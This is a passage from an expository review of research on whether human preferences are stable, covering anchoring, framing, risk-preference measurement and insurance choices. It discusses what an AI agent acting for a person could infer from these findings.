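An agent that learned from the separate decisions would conclude that the person is cautious about gains and bold about losses, and it would keep choosing combinations that the person would reject if they saw the totals. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people frame many real decisions separately, and thought that people could not combine the options in something like an investment portfolio without computational aids. An agent could combine them, but this would not help with the epidemic problem, because both wordings already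 give enough information to calculate the outcomes and nothing shows which is the right way to look at 600 lives.

### Judging options together or apart

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, varied whether people saw an option alone or beside another. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, although the evidence for that difference alone was weak (p = 0.1).

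A companion study asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer who would work in a language called KY. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| Candidate | Students who saw both | Students who saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
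| 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Everyone answered with a salary, so the match between the question and the answer scale can't explain this reversal. Hsee proposed instead that some attributes mean little without a comparison. The students knew their university's grades well, and on a four-point scale they rated their ability to judge a grade average at 3.7, but only 2.1 for the number of KY programs. Someone who sees only one candidate has little idea whether 70 programs is a lot, so they rely on the grades. Seeing a second candidate lets them compare the numbers of programs.

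The same thing can happen when money competes with fairness. In an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People can see that an equal split looks fair without comparing it to anything, but they need a second offer to see that $500 is the smaller sum.

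Seeing two options gives people information, so part of the shift is probably learning. A music student who will use a dictionary for years has reason to care about 10,000 extra entries. But a comparison can also magnify differences that stop mattering once the person takes one option home, such as the difference between two shades of white paint.

A purchase history tells an agent what the person bought but usually leaves out what else they saw. An agent that asks for approval of one flight at a time puts the person in the same position as the students with one candidate. They will react to whatever they can judge on its own, like a 5 a.m. departure, and overlook whatever needs a comparison, like a change fee. An agent that stores the rejected options along with each choice could at least distinguish judgments made by comparing options from judgments of a single option.

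### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

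The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. An arbitrary number (an anchor) had changed how much the students would pay but left their prices in a sensible order, a combination called coherent arbitrariness.

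Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person's first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose someone finds any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an ordinary bottle of wine, and any price from $10 to $50 acceptable for a rare one. An offer of $25 falls inside both ranges, so they could accept or refuse it for either bottle. But once they agree to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, the rare one must be worth more than $25 to them.

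In the next experiments, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing, and they had no market price to copy. In one version, 90 students priced three lengths of the noise, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest.

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
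| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. Either group's prices alone could suggest a stable dislike of noise, but the two groups' prices differed for every length of noise.

We can write a person's price as k × f(length), where f describes how the price grows with length and k sets its overall level. In a version with smaller payments, the anchor changed k but not f, since the ratios between prices were the same whether the anchor was 10 cents or 50 cents. An agent that watched one person name several prices could learn f and predict the next price well without ever discovering that an arbitrary anchor had set k. Testing for consistency would not reveal this, because a person who remembers past answers and sticks to them will look rational.

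Experience didn't remove the anchor's effect over nine rounds. In another experiment, 44 students saw all three anchors, one before each noise. Those whose anchors fell from 90 cents to 10 asked for 63 cents to hear the last noise, while those whose anchors rose from 10 cents to 90 asked for 45. An auction didn't remove the effect either. Bids converged within each small group, but the level depended on the group's anchor.

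The anchor changed the price of the noise but not its place in a ranking of annoyances, where it came just below missing a bus and about level with buying spoiled milk. Nor did it clearly change whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, although 44 students are too few to rule out a modest effect. In the last experiment, which didn't involve money, the anchor did affect how people traded the noise against a drink of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, they would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise after an anchor of one minute, and about twice as much, 162 seconds, after an anchor of three minutes. An agent may therefore not be able to avoid anchoring effects by relying on comparisons between experiences instead of dollar figures.

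### Weak replications and a dispute over noise

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer gave each student a random number as an anchor, and 79 students then named the lowest price at which they would sell six goods. The correlations between the anchor and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. In the repeat, only the correlation for a financial calculator was statistically significant.

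The anchoring effect on the calculator's price looks like chance. Students with the highest numbers wanted about three times as much to sell it as those with the lowest, but when the team asked 78 other students what they would pay for it, the high-number group offered less than the low-number group. In another version, the team left out the explanation of the pricing procedure, in case it had weakened the effect, and again found little anchoring. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring for lotteries. They acknowledge that moving from a classroom to a laboratory may have affected the results, which would mean that the effect is fragile.

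Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the first noise experiment and also reported that it failed to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on the blog Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), that the new data could not support that conclusion. The high anchor raised prices by about 29%, half the original effect, with a p-value of 0.25, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, where rounding hides differences and there is hardly any room to go lower. The reply is convincing about that experiment, but it doesn't support the shopping result, which Fudenberg and colleagues tested separately and with more people than the original had.

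Later work supports both sides. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment and finds that high and low anchors separate people's answers by 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, and the shopping experiment had both features. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and warned that even their average effect is an upper bound. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, a plainly random price did not change a large sample's valuations of a bottle of wine.

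The most realistic evidence comes from *Anchoring in payment*, which includes sixteen field studies with 21,997 people in pay-what-you-want sales. Low anchors moved real payments more than high ones, and refinements that should have strengthened anchoring made no difference. Hypothetical versions of the same sales produced the large, reliable effects seen in the laboratory. A survey that an agent sends its principal is closer to the hypothetical versions.

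So the claim that a random number can triple what someone pays for a keyboard now looks doubtful as a general rule. But an agent will mostly meet anchors that look relevant and sometimes are, such as list prices, last year's bill and its own earlier suggestions. A person who adjusts what they are willing to pay toward last year's bill may be learning the going rate. An agent also can't easily correct for anchoring by working out how suggestible its principal is. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that measures of a person's susceptibility are unreliable.

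### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory says that people construct a value by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about having an item and what is good about having the money, and answering each from memory. The earlier question brings up more reasons, partly because those reasons then interfere with recalling others. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would give to get it, a gap usually attributed to the feeling of loss when giving something up. In their account, the gap arises because owners start with reasons to keep the item, while non-owners start with reasons to do without it.

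The researchers had people list their thoughts and scored the order:

score = 2 × (median position of value-lowering thoughts − median position of value-raising thoughts) ÷ number of thoughts

If someone lists two thoughts in favor of a mug and then two against, the median positions of the two groups are 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. Owners averaged 0.62 and non-owners 0.26. The researchers also told people which question to consider first, and reversing the natural order shrank the gap in prices or removed it. This is evidence that the thoughts weren't just justifications for a price people had already settled on.

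If this is right, a past price reflects which reasons came to mind first that day, and the reasons themselves may be more stable than the price. An agent could ask for reasons on both sides, in one order this month and the opposite order the next, and see whether the price changes. It should also expect to influence the answer if it starts by giving a reason of its own. Even a true and relevant remark, such as "You haven't used the gym since May", determines which question about the membership the person considers first.

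### Amounts judged by rank

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown's *Decision by Sampling* (2006) explains how people judge amounts without assuming a stored scale of value. In its account, a person compares an amount with a handful of others, from memory or from the screen, and counts how many are smaller. The amount's subjective size is the share of the others that it exceeds.

Suppose a traveler remembers train fares of $10, $15, $20, $25 and $60. A $30 fare exceeds four of the five, so its subjective size is 0.8. A $50 fare also exceeds four, so it feels no larger than the $30 fare. For another traveler, who remembers fares of $20, $35, $40, $45 and $60, the $30 fare has a subjective size of 0.2 and the $50 fare 0.8.

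The $50 train takes 2 hours and the $30 train takes 3, and both travelers remember journeys of 1, 2.5, 4, 6 and 9 hours. Two hours exceeds one of these times and 3 hours exceeds two, so the saved hour is worth 0.2 to each traveler. If time and money count equally, the first traveler takes the fast train, because the extra $20 registers as no loss. The second takes the slow train, because the same $20 registers as a loss of 0.6. An observer would conclude that they put different prices on an hour, although they differ only in the fares they have seen.

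The theory also explains why an extra dollar usually matters less as sums grow. Small sums are more common in daily life than large ones, so a sum's rank rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the sum grows. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris tested this in 2015 by changing the spread of amounts in a set of choices, and the utility curves they fitted changed shape. This result may not support the theory, because fitting a slightly wrong formula to two different sets of questions can also produce two different curves.

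On this account, an agent that infers preferences from past choices would need to know what prices the person had been seeing at the time. Its predictions should fail when the person moves to a more expensive city, then recover as the new prices accumulate in memory. Each shortlist the agent showed would also add to the sample of prices the person remembers.

### Where people look

Schkade and Johnson's timing data suggested that attention differs between choosing and pricing, and eye tracking can follow attention within a single choice. In *Visual Fixations and the Computation and Comparison of Value in Simple Choice* (2010), Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel recorded the gaze of 39 people choosing between snacks they had already rated. People tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, even after allowing for the ratings.

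In their model, evidence builds up until one snack is far enough ahead, and the snack the person isn't looking at counts for only about 0.3 of its value. If the snacks are rated 5 and 4, the evidence moves toward the higher-rated snack at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 while the person looks at it, and toward the lower-rated one at 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 while they look at that one. The lower-rated snack therefore tends to be chosen if it gets more than about 60% of the looking time.

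People may also look longer at what they already favor. Armel, Beaumel and Rangel controlled for this in 2008 by setting how long each snack stayed on the screen, and longer exposure made people somewhat more likely to choose an appealing snack. In this model, a person's liking for each snack is stable and only their attention varies. An agent could therefore infer the person's tastes from many choices if it knew what they had looked at. Otherwise, it may mistake an effect of the page layout for a preference for the snack.

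### Stable tastes with something else moving

In their work on context effects, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues treat the value a person attaches to each level of an attribute as constant, while the attribute's weight depends on the task and the other options. A $100 difference in rent counts for more when every apartment on the list costs between $900 and $1,100 than when rents run from $500 to $1,500. If they are right, an agent could learn once how someone values different levels of rent, but would have to estimate the weight of rent again for each kind of list. This may be easier for familiar goods. According to Hsee and colleagues, Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that changing the range affected judgments only of unfamiliar things.

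Another possibility is that people hold a single value for each option but make random errors, which are larger under some methods than others. David Butler and Graham Loomes argued in 2007 that such imprecision can explain much of the preference reversal pattern. For example, a person might value an 81% chance of $16 at $12 and a 19% chance of $56 at $11, and always choose the first. When asked to price each gamble, they state its true value three times out of four and otherwise name a random amount between zero and its top prize.

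Their average price is $11 for the safer bet and about $15 for the long shot, because a careless answer can be too high by much more when the prize is $56. They price the long shot above the safer bet about 33% of the time, despite always choosing the safer one. Someone with the two values swapped makes the opposite reversal only about 9% of the time, so errors alone can produce more reversals in one direction than the other.

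If random error were the whole explanation, an agent could ask repeatedly and take the median, which recovers both true values in this example, though the average does not. But this works only if the errors are independent each time, and people who remember their first price may just repeat it. Random error also can't explain the epidemic problem, because careless choices can pull a 72% majority toward an even split but not past it to 22%.

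### Uncertainty about one's own answer

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), asked people to make a decision and then say how sure they were that it was the best one for them. Less certain people responded less to changes in the probabilities in front of them. Enke and Graeber explain this as a mixture:

answer = λ × considered answer + (1 − λ) × default

The default is some middling response that a person would give before thinking, and λ falls as they become less sure.

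The formula can produce two hourly prices from a single value. Suppose someone's considered price is $20 an hour, their default answer is $40, and λ is one half. Asked what they would pay to skip a one-hour queue, they say 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $40 = $30. For a four-hour queue, they say 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $40 = $60, or $15 an hour. An agent might wrongly infer that the person gets used to queueing, when they only found the question hard.

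An agent could easily ask people how sure they are, then give unsure answers less weight or correct for their tendency to fall toward the middle of the range. The correction assumes that the person has a considered preference behind the unsure answer. Someone who has never thought about whether to move closer to their parents may report the same low confidence without having any such preference.

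In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea compared how people value lotteries and what he calls deterministic mirrors. A lottery might pay the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, of which 10 hold $25 and the rest are empty. Its mirror has the same boxes but pays their average, $2.50, for certain. Because the mirror carries no risk, people's taste for risk should not affect how they value it. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same pattern as lotteries, which suggests that the difficulty of adding up the boxes caused the pattern.

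Daniel Banki, Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected that many participants had not understood the mirrors. They reported that among people who answered the comprehension questions correctly, prices for mirrors were much closer to the certain payment, while the usual pattern remained for lotteries. On that reading, mirrors and lotteries drew similar prices because participants were confused, and people do have real attitudes to risk.

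An agent would treat the same purchase differently under the two readings. Suppose its principal regularly pays $4 for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $25. If trouble with the arithmetic explains the purchases, the agent should show that the ticket is worth $2.50 on average and expect the person to stop buying. If the person understands this and still buys the ticket, the agent has learned something about what they like.

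## Surveys and repeated tests of stability over time and across domains

Most of the experiments so far tested people in a single session, so they can show that people's answers conflict but not which preferences last. Someone who sets too high a selling price on a long-shot bet at a casino might still be the most cautious of their friends at both 25 and 55. Researchers have to measure the same people in several ways, then measure them again months or years later. They have done this most thoroughly for willingness to take risks.

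Researchers look for rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their position relative to one another when measured again, and convergent validity, the degree to which different measures of what is supposedly the same trait agree. They report both as correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. By the standards in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a measure should correlate about 0.8 with itself when people take it again a week or two later, and two measures of the same thing should correlate at least 0.5.

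If scores on two measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, someone above the median on one has about an 80% chance of being above the median on the other. The chance is 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 53% at 0.1, barely above the 50% expected with no correlation.

### A general factor of risk preference

The best evidence for a stable, general preference comes from Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk taking:

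- 22 were self-descriptions, such as how willing a person is to take risks in general or with their health.
- 8 asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking, gambling or taking drugs.
- 9 came from behavioral tasks, most of them with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

The researchers then looked for a common influence behind the scores, much as intelligence researchers look for one behind different mental tests. Their model splits each score into three parts:

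score = a × general factor + b × specific factor + remainder

The general factor can affect every measure, while a specific factor affects only a group of them, such as those about health, investing or traffic. The sizes of a and b vary by measure.

The model explained 31% of the variance in the scores, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor explained little or none of the variance in the behavioral tasks. A stricter version of the model explained 53% of the variance, half of it through the general factor, but it included only 13 measures, none of them behavioral tasks.

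Six months later, 109 of the participants took all the measures again. Their scores on the general factor correlated 0.85 with their earlier scores, which is close to what researchers find for intelligence and personality. The correlations averaged 0.68 for single self-descriptions and 0.46 for the tasks. So people have some lasting tendency that shows up both when they describe their attitudes to health, money and sport and when they report how much they smoke and gamble. A six-month retest of 109 young adults can't show whether that tendency lasts for decades.

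Nearly all the measures that share the factor are self-reports, so it could partly reflect a consistent self-image. Frey and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, citing research on impulsiveness in which people's self-descriptions correlate about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know them, and behavioral tasks only about 0.1. They also suggest that people answer such questions by recalling typical episodes from their lives. If so, people could construct an answer every time and still give much the same one, because they draw on the same memories.

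Self-reported risk preferences still vary by domain. Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, gave 3,123 American adults a 30-item questionnaire about ethical, financial, health, social and recreational risks. A general factor accounted for 38% of the explained variance and specific factors for 62%. A model with only a general factor fitted the answers badly. An agent that knew only how willing its principal was to take risks overall would fail to recognize, for example, someone who climbs mountains but keeps all their savings in the bank.

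### Why the tasks disagree

The average correlation between the behavioral tasks in the 2017 study was only 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants on every task and averaged each person's ranks, the results looked almost like averages of random ranks.

Four of the same researchers examined six tasks more closely in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), with Andreas Pedroni as first author. According to Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, people's apparent risk preferences varied substantially between tasks even after Pedroni and colleagues allowed for measurement error and skill with numbers. People also didn't use the same way of deciding, such as the one prospect theory describes, in every task. Pedroni and colleagues took this to suggest that people construct a risk preference when a task requires one. Frey and colleagues consider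 the same explanation, since the tasks differ in instructions, format and framing, and each may bring different considerations to mind.

The two 2017 papers are compatible, because people may have a lasting tendency that shapes how they live and describe themselves and still decide on the spot what to do with an unfamiliar gamble.

Holzmeister and Stefan ran their own comparison of four tasks with 198 students in Innsbruck. In one task, students collected boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, and lost everything if one of their boxes held a hidden bomb. In another, they picked one of six lotteries, which ranged from a sure €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing. The other two were lists of choices.

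For each pair of tasks, the researchers checked whether a single level of risk aversion could explain a student's choices in both. On average, it could for 2.8 of the six pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. The real results looked much like those of a simulation in which each choice came from a different, randomly picked student. The real students were slightly more consistent than that, because their choices in different tasks correlated at between 0.22 and 0.37.

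The students also rated how risky each of their choices was, and on average these ratings rose and fell with the risks they had taken. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that people who know they are taking more risk in one task than another are not simply making mistakes. This is a fair argument against carelessness as the explanation, but people can know they took more risk in one task without thinking that their choice there shows how much risk they want to take.

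*The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* compared three methods in a sample that wasn't limited to students, and also got considerably different estimates of people's risk preferences. Some people may find the questions confusing, and others may not know their own preferences. An agent could get better answers from confused people by explaining the options more clearly, but this won't uncover a preference that someone hasn't formed.

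### What half a million respondents add

A single study's results can depend on which measures it happens to use. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore pooled 33 long-running surveys, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. It estimated the reliability of each type of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error.

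| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behavior | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability varied widely around the averages. Among the frequency measures, it was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, so an agent estimating how cautious its principal is should ask more than one question.

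Bagaïni and colleagues separate error from real change with this formula:

correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

Here c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. Suppose reliability is 0.61, c is 0.5 and s is 0.8. The correlation would be 0.55 after one year, 0.40 after five and 0.31 after twenty. It falls quickly at first and then levels off, because half of the reliable differences never change. The surveys showed a broadly similar mixture of change and long-term stability. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age, so what an agent learns about a 22-year-old will probably go out of date sooner than what it learns about a 50-year-old.

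Agreement between measures was much weaker than stability over time. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. For measures of different types, it was 0.15 between self-descriptions and tasks, 0.06 between self-descriptions and reported behavior, and 0.02 between tasks and reported behavior. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that how often people take a risk also depends on opportunity and addiction. For example, someone without a car can't drive recklessly, and a cautious person may smoke heavily because they can't quit.

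Whether two measures covered the same domain explained 11.2% of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. Differences in reliability explained less than 1%, even though two noisy measures can't correlate strongly.

That result doesn't mean that noise leaves the correlations untouched. Psychologists estimate what a correlation would be without random error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Applying this to the averages gives:

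- two behavioral tasks: 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80
- a self-description and a task: 0.15 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.38
- a self-description and reported behavior: 0.06 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.60) = 0.10

These numbers are rough because they mix averages over different sets of measures, and because the correction can badly inflate correlations when reliability is as low as 0.25. With the 2017 study's figures, the same calculation for two tasks gives only 0.08 ÷ 0.46 = 0.17, so it isn't clear how much the tasks have in common once noise is accounted for. Noise explains very little of the gap between how people describe themselves and how often they take risks, because both kinds of measure are fairly reliable but only weakly correlated.

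### Whether a skydiver should buy riskier stocks

An agent might know a lot about someone's hobbies and health before it sees them invest. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, tested whether such knowledge helps predict choices about money. They gave 304 people a questionnaire about risks in six domains, then 120 choices between a sure payment of $3 to $7 and a gamble, and paid out one of the choices. They used the choices to calculate how much more than the sure payment the gamble had to pay on average before a person would take it.

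A general attitude to risk, extracted from all six domains, predicted this premium better (standardized coefficient −0.168) than the part of risk attitude specific to investing (−0.124), and only the general attitude's coefficient was statistically significant. Someone whose general willingness to take risks is one standard deviation above average would demand a premium about a sixth of a standard deviation lower. This effect is small, and the difference between the two coefficients is even smaller. The researchers had to adjust their model after the first version fitted poorly, and 41 people had no measurable premium because they never switched between the sure payment and the gamble.

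Reeck and colleagues acknowledge that Dohmen and colleagues found the opposite in 2011: questions about a specific domain predicted behavior in that domain better than a general question did. The two studies used different questionnaires and outcomes. Insurance records allow a similar test with larger stakes. An agent that learns that the person it serves skydives should adjust that person's investment portfolio only a little.

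### Preferences during a pandemic

Measurements taken years apart can also miss short-term changes in preferences. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, surveyed Dutch adults aged 40 to 70 every day for most of March and December 2020, when news of COVID-19 hospital admissions was hard to avoid. Each person answered 20 questions about dividing €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, from which the researchers estimated their risk aversion and patience.

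The study had 2,266 usable sets of answers, 2,020 from March and 246 from December. Nobody answered daily, and different people answered on different days, so the comparison is mostly between people who happened to respond when admissions were rising quickly and people who responded when they weren't.

People who answered on days of faster growth were more cautious and more patient. With a large rise in the growth rate, of about 73 percentage points, the median annual discount rate fell from 2.3% to 0.8%, which would raise the present value of €10,000 due in five years from about €8,930 to €9,610. Risk aversion, measured by the curvature of the utility function, rose from 1.687 to 1.774. Someone facing an even chance of a €20,000 or €40,000 income would then accept a sure income of about €27,010 in its place, down from €27,150. The change in patience could matter to an agent that manages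 savings, but the change in risk aversion is too small to matter much.

There are reasons to treat both with caution. Everyone surveyed on the same day saw the same national figure, so the study's thousands of answers reflect only 53 days of news. The analysis accounts for people who answered twice, but not for everything else that people surveyed on the same day had in common, so it probably overstates how certain the link is. Changes within the same person were not statistically significant. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no link with admissions, which Goossens and Knoef attribute to the questions being too coarse.

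Median risk aversion was 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December, so a researcher who compared only those two months would have missed the daily swings, if they are real. An agent could make the opposite mistake by asking about retirement savings on one frightening day and treating the answer as settled.

### Broad values and the reasons behind them

Risk is only one of the things an agent has to weigh. Perhaps people's tradeoffs in different domains come from more basic values, which an agent could learn once. The most widely used account of such values is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines them as broad life goals that guide a person across situations. *Research on value development in the school context* describes how the theory arranges ten of them in a circle:

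- self-transcendence: universalism and benevolence
- conservation: tradition, conformity and security
- self-enhancement: power and achievement
- openness to change: stimulation and self-direction

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between self-enhancement and openness. Neighboring values support each other, and values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. For instance, someone who spends the weekend helping a friend move may have to give up a chance to impress their boss.

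The circle therefore describes tradeoffs between values but doesn't quantify them. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, values on opposite sides of the circle correlated negatively, and so did the behaviors that express them. This fits the theory, but the study scored each value relative to the child's own average, which by itself makes some of the correlations negative.

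Values are also fairly stable over time. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) followed Germans who were about 21 in 1990 until they were in their mid to late 40s. Correlations between consecutive survey waves ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 and tended to rise as the participants got older, going from 0.46 to 0.72 for conservation. A correlation of 0.5 still allows many people's values to change relative to other people's, and *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists some of the causes that Schwartz proposed, such as war, physical decline, marriage, parenthood and retirement. People might rely most at these times on an agent that has known them for years. The evidence is thinner than for risk, since *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time.

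*Human Values Across the Lifespan* cites research linking people's values to their behavior, including voting, career choices, helping others and delinquency. These links suggest which choices a person leans toward, but they don't show how much salary a benevolent person would give up for a job that helps others.

Ratings may also stay stable because nobody has questioned them. In *Values as Truisms* (1998), the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that many values are truisms, beliefs that almost everyone shares and few people have had to defend. Participants who were asked to think through their reasons for holding particular values then changed their ratings of those values more than other participants did. The effect was smaller when the researchers had first given participants arguments supporting the values.

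A person could rate equality highly for twenty years and still revise the rating within an hour of being asked why. The new rating might reflect better judgment, or just whichever reasons were easiest to put into words. An agent that starts by asking the person it serves to explain their values can't assume the answers describe the values they held before the conversation. But if it doesn't ask, it may rely on a rating the person would abandon after a few minutes' thought.

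### More cautious than most, but at what price?

All the correlations in this research measure how people differ from one another. An agent needs to know the size of one person's tradeoff weight, and everyone's weights can change greatly even when the correlation is perfect.

Suppose four drivers would pay $100, $200, $400 and $800 a year for a car safety feature that cuts their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A widely reported crash then triples these amounts to $300, $600, $1,200 and $2,400. The correlation between the two sets of prices is 1, but the amount the third driver would pay per death prevented has risen from $4 million to $12 million. If the feature costs $700 a year, an agent acting for this driver should turn it down before the crash and buy it afterwards.

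The tradeoff can change direction. Holzmeister and Stefan imagine a group in which half the people collect 60 boxes in the bomb task and pick the third of the six lotteries, while half collect 70 boxes and pick the fourth. The second half take more risk in both tasks, so the correlation is again 1. The table shows what each person gives up, on average, compared with the choice that pays best.

| | Bomb task | Six lotteries |
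|---|---|---|
| More cautious half | Gives up €0.50 to take more risk | Gives up €1.50 to take less risk |
| Less cautious half | Gives up €2.00 to take more risk | Gives up €0.75 to take less risk |

Everyone pays for risk in the first task and for safety in the second. Even an agent that knew exactly where the person it serves ranked in the group would not know whether to spend that person's money on more risk or less.

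This example is invented, but the students' real choices also implied different prices for the same risk. Holzmeister and Stefan estimated average risk aversion at 0.838 from one list of choices and 0.387 from the six lotteries. An even chance of €10 or €30 is worth €20 on average. Under the first estimate, a typical student would accept as little as €17.75 for certain instead, giving up €2.25 to avoid the risk. Under the second, the student would accept as little as €18.97, giving up €1.03.

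A low correlation can be misleading too. Holzmeister and Stefan show that people with perfectly stable preferences can produce a correlation near zero if each task sorts them into a few coarse groups and the tasks use different cutoffs. The average of 0.17 therefore doesn't prove that people have no consistent exchange rates. To test whether they do, researchers have to compare the amounts directly.

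Knowing how a person compares with others can give an agent a first guess if it also knows what people in general would pay. Suppose the median driver would pay $500 a year for the safety feature, and a driver one standard deviation above average in willingness to pay would pay twice as much. The person the agent serves claims to be more cautious than about 84% of people, which is one standard deviation above average. If self-described caution correlates 0.17 with willingness to pay, the agent's best guess rises from $500 to about $560. About two-thirds of equally cautious people would name a price between $285 and $1,110, so the agent still couldn't tell whether this person would pay $700. The $500 median would also depend on how someone had asked the other drivers.

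## Records of real choices in insurance, savings and time

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people who knew that a researcher was asking. People also buy insurance, pick pension funds and order taxis outside experiments, with real money at stake. Employers, insurers and app designers still decide what the options are and how they look, but economists can check whether the same person makes similar tradeoffs in different settings.

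### Six benefit choices at one company

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied 12,752 US employees of Alcoa, an aluminum producer, in *How General Are Risk Preferences*. For 2004 the company introduced new health, prescription drug and dental plans and changed the prices of its short-term and long-term disability insurance. Employees chose a level of cover in each of these five domains. In a sixth, their 401(k) retirement account, they decided how much of their contributions to put into two nearly risk-free funds.

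With one partial exception, the options within a domain differed only in how much financial risk the employee kept. For example, the deductible on family health plans, which is the amount the family pays before the insurer does, ranged from $3,000 to zero. The researchers could therefore rank employees' choices by risk and test whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in another.

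The choices were correlated to varying degrees. The rank correlation was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.40 between health and drug plans, and 0.17 to 0.28 between the other pairs of insurance choices. The correlation between the retirement account choice and each insurance choice was only 0.03 to 0.06.

Einav and colleagues had expected the insurance choices to be less predictive. An employee's choices in the other five domains explained 23% of the variation in health plan choices, while age, sex, wage and other demographic details explained 4%. For retirement account choices, insurance choices explained only 0.4% of the variation, while demographic details explained 4%. An agent planning someone's investments would therefore learn more from their demographic details than from their insurance policies.

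The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers controlled for predicted and actual claims, so they don't arise mainly because sicker employees buy more of every kind of cover. The link to the retirement account was just as weak among new hires, who had made all six choices recently, so old, forgotten decisions don't explain its weakness. It was also weak among employees with similar amounts of home equity. But the researchers couldn't see people's other investments, and someone with risky retirement funds may keep a large safe balance elsewhere.

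A shared attitude to risk, like the general factor that surveys find, may explain only part of the stronger links among the insurance choices. Employees made all five choices on one worksheet during one enrollment period, and about a quarter took the safest option every time. Some of them may be very cautious, but others may follow a rule like "get the best cover" without weighing its price.

### One level of caution for all six choices

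Like the survey correlations, these rankings don't show how much anyone would pay to get rid of a given risk. Alcoa's prices suggest that these amounts varied a lot between domains, even though similar shares of employees bought the safest option in each.

| Insurance | Extra yearly premium, safest over riskiest option | Average extra cost covered | Share choosing the safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | $1,017 | $1,416 | 52% |
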